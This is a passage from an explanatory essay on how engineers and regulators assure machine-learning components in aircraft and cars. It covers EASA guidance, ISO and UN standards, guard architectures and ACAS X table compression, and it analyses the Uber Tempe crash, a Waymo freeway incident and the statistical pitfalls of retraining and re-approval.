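EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes a process called learning assurance. Since engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, they have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough on data it has not seen. The conventional V-shaped process runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds stages for managing data, training the model and verifying it, which turns the V into a W.

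The data requirements are heavy. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the verification leaves no safety gaps in the design domain, and suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each. Each added property multiplies the number of boxes, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

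The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation grades software from level A (a failure could be catastrophic) to level E (a failure would not affect safety). EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It gives the lack of operating experience as one reason, and adds that it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of its objectives at the higher levels. These limits roughly match what engineers can currently assure. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that conventional assurance has worked up to level C for a few uses, such as reading runway signs, but that the standard methods are insufficient above that level.

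The 2024 guidance also assumes that developers freeze the model before approval. A network that kept adjusting its weights in flight would no longer be the one the assessors had examined.

None of this was binding by September 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are meant to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation, and cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

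Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) extended the paper's scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise from a distance or be absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft, reports that the limits on criticality have also changed. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would have the most catastrophic effects. The 2024 issue had ruled out such reductions. If the essay is right, regulators would for the first time give credit for accidents that a learned component prevents, the kind of evidence driverless-car companies rely on.

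The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the joint standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European half of the committee, lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that the standard was still unpublished on 2 October. The committee plans to publish its analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027, so developers of learned controllers will probably wait longest for detailed guidance.

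### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the carmakers' main safety standard, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A detector that misses a cyclist because its training data contained few cyclists is working as trained, so the miss is not a malfunction in this sense.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but whose specification or performance is inadequate. Engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the danger from known hazards by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and they search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving. The search is open-ended because nobody can count the hazards that remain undiscovered.

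ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI components in vehicles. It covers data, training, verification, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires. Like AMLAS, it leaves developers to justify their own targets.

UN Regulation 157, which is legally binding in the countries that apply it, took effect in 2021. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and management, and the car must pass track and road tests. The UN's vehicle forum has since worked on a broader regulation for driverless vehicles, centred on the manufacturer's safety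 case. The United States does not take part in this approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless operation.

### Where to place the trust

These rules don't specify which part of the machine the argument should mostly rely on. Zheng and colleagues would rely as little as possible on the learned model. They want software architects to draw explicit boundaries around it and write a contract for each boundary. For a pedestrian detector, the contract would list assumptions, such as sensor quality and weather, and the properties the output should have if those assumptions hold. The detector would also report the evidence for each detection and how long it remains valid. If an assumption failed, the detector would have to report "unknown", and a verified controller could take over.

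This makes the argument much smaller, because assessors have to understand only the guard and the contract, which are short enough to read. Developers can replace the model behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar case in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning, so they would surround the learned parts with simpler systems that engineers understand. The F-16's ground-avoidance system shows how well a guard can work when it has a reliable map of the ground.

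A car has no such map of pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, and that both the guards and the learned components then need assurance. Neither a contract nor a fallback that relies on the same camera helps if the detector wrongly reports a clear road with high confidence. Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda but have no field results.

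EASA and the National Academies committee put more effort into the component itself, through data requirements, verification and tests of generalisation. Their best argument is that perception has no substitute. If only the camera network can recognise a person in the road, someone has to establish how well it does so.

Christensen and colleagues give an unusually complete example. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, gets its advice from a table that lists the best manoeuvre for each situation. The table for one version is more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, while a current flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified versions. They compared every entry with the network's answer and stored the entries the network got wrong in a small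 correction table. In flight, the software would look in the correction table first and use the network only if it found nothing there.

The best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the table's entries, and the correction tables covered the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table in the horizontal version and more than ten times smaller in the vertical one. It gives the correct answer at every listed point, which is far stronger evidence than any test on a sample of images. This guarantee does not extend to inputs between the points. An earlier version of the method verified continuous regions, but for a smaller set of situations.

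The method works because the original table is a complete specification. The network only compresses the table, so engineers can check each of its outputs against the original. The method can't be used for a network that labels street images, because nobody has a table of all such images with their correct labels. It also doesn't correct the original table if the designers misjudged how pilots respond.

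Pilots object to relying on the component for a different reason. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude most deep networks, however well they performed.

Driverless-car companies can answer that passengers and pedestrians care about performance. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is evidence about the whole machine, including interactions that no component test would reveal and situations that nobody listed. If a regulator had kept the cars off the road until someone could explain every weight in their networks, many more people would have been injured.

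But somebody has to approve the first million miles before there is a driving record, and that record applies only to the roads, weather and software that produced it. Waymo recognises this, and its published method combines driving data with hazard analysis, simulation and other evidence in a safety case. The companies' position is therefore less extreme than an appeal to mileage alone.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether engineers have an independent reference for checking the learned component. With a terrain map or a complete table, they can make a strong argument before deployment. For a pedestrian detector, they have only labelled samples and a radar with its own blind spots, so part of the argument has to rest on evidence from operation. This favours starting with low speeds, a narrow design domain and a human who is ready and actually able to intervene.

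### Tempe, 18 March 2018

In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. A human operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done.

The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. A car needs about 40 metres to stop from that speed on dry asphalt, including half a second before the brakes act. Over the next few seconds, the perception software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. This part of the failure was in recognition, the kind of task that developers give to learned components.

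The car had detected an object, so the unstable labels need not have been fatal, but the surrounding design made them so. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving into the car's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms. If the car had braked hard immediately and the brakes had taken half a second to act, it would still have hit the pedestrian, but at about 50 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

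Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the encounter, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. This is good evidence for independent guards, although simulations by the system's manufacturer may overstate its performance.

The last safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. A safety case would have relied heavily on the sub-claim that "the operator will intervene in time", and an assessor would have asked for evidence that people stay alert during hours of uneventful driving.

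### The freeway closure

The separation is harder to make for Waymo's most recent incident. Fortune reported in November 2026 that several of the company's driverless cars had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued its service on city streets.

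The perception networks may have missed the cones and signs, or they may have recognised them but the planning software did not infer that the road was closed. The second explanation seems more likely for the patrol cars, because a car that tries to drive around an obstacle has presumably detected it. The software may have had no way to represent police cars across a road as an instruction to stop. Even then, the fault could have been in a trained network or in hand-written rules, because planning can itself be learned.

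A guard that only prevents collisions would not have intervened, just as in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's mileage was also little evidence of safety on freeways, because the company's comparison with human drivers excludes them. The pause in effect withdraws one claim from the safety case and keeps the rest. That is sensible as long as the closed freeway did not expose a weakness that also affects driving on city streets, such as difficulty with temporary road signs.

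### Finding, retraining and approving again

After such an incident, developers can follow the National Academies committee's outer loop and retrain the network on similar situations. They then test the new version, seek approval if the rules require it, and release it.

Retraining changes the network that the safety case covers. It can adjust every weight, so retraining to improve detection on construction sites may also alter how the network responds to children. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 10,000 people in a test and the new one misses 80. The new version may detect 50 of the people the old one missed but miss 30 whom the old one detected. If most of those 30 use wheelchairs, the developer has a new hazard that the lower overall miss rate does not show.

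Engineers limit the damage with regression tests, which repeat every case that earlier versions handled correctly. These tests wear out with use. A detector with a true miss rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If a developer retrains such a detector 20 times and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

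1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

even though none of the versions is better than the others. Successive versions resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but a developer who keeps retraining until the test comes out clean can't treat the final result as a fresh one. The problem is worse if the failed cases go into the training data, because the test then measures partly what the network has memorised. A final test therefore needs encounters that played no part in training or in choosing between versions.

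A well-divided safety case makes it clear which evidence must be renewed after a change. After the shuttle's camera network is retrained, the stopping-distance calculation and the radar tests still hold. The camera's miss rate needs new evidence, and so does the claim that the camera and radar miss different people, since the new network may now share a weakness with the radar. Zheng and colleagues want contracts to have version numbers and to change together with the model, its training data and its design domain. EASA (2026) advises regulators to ask how developers will detect and manage declining performance and changes in the data after deployment.

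Engineers can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one drives, and examine the moments when the two disagree. This quickly gives them realistic data at no risk to anyone on the road. But the old version's actions determine what the cameras record next. If the new version would have braked earlier or moved left, the recordings don't show what would have happened next, so the developer still needs simulation and a cautious release to a few vehicles.

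Re-approval is easiest where a complete specification exists. Christensen and colleagues can retrain their collision-avoidance network, compare it again with every entry in the original table, and produce a new correction table. The shuttle's developer has no complete specification to compare against, so it has to run new tests with new people stepping in front of the bus.
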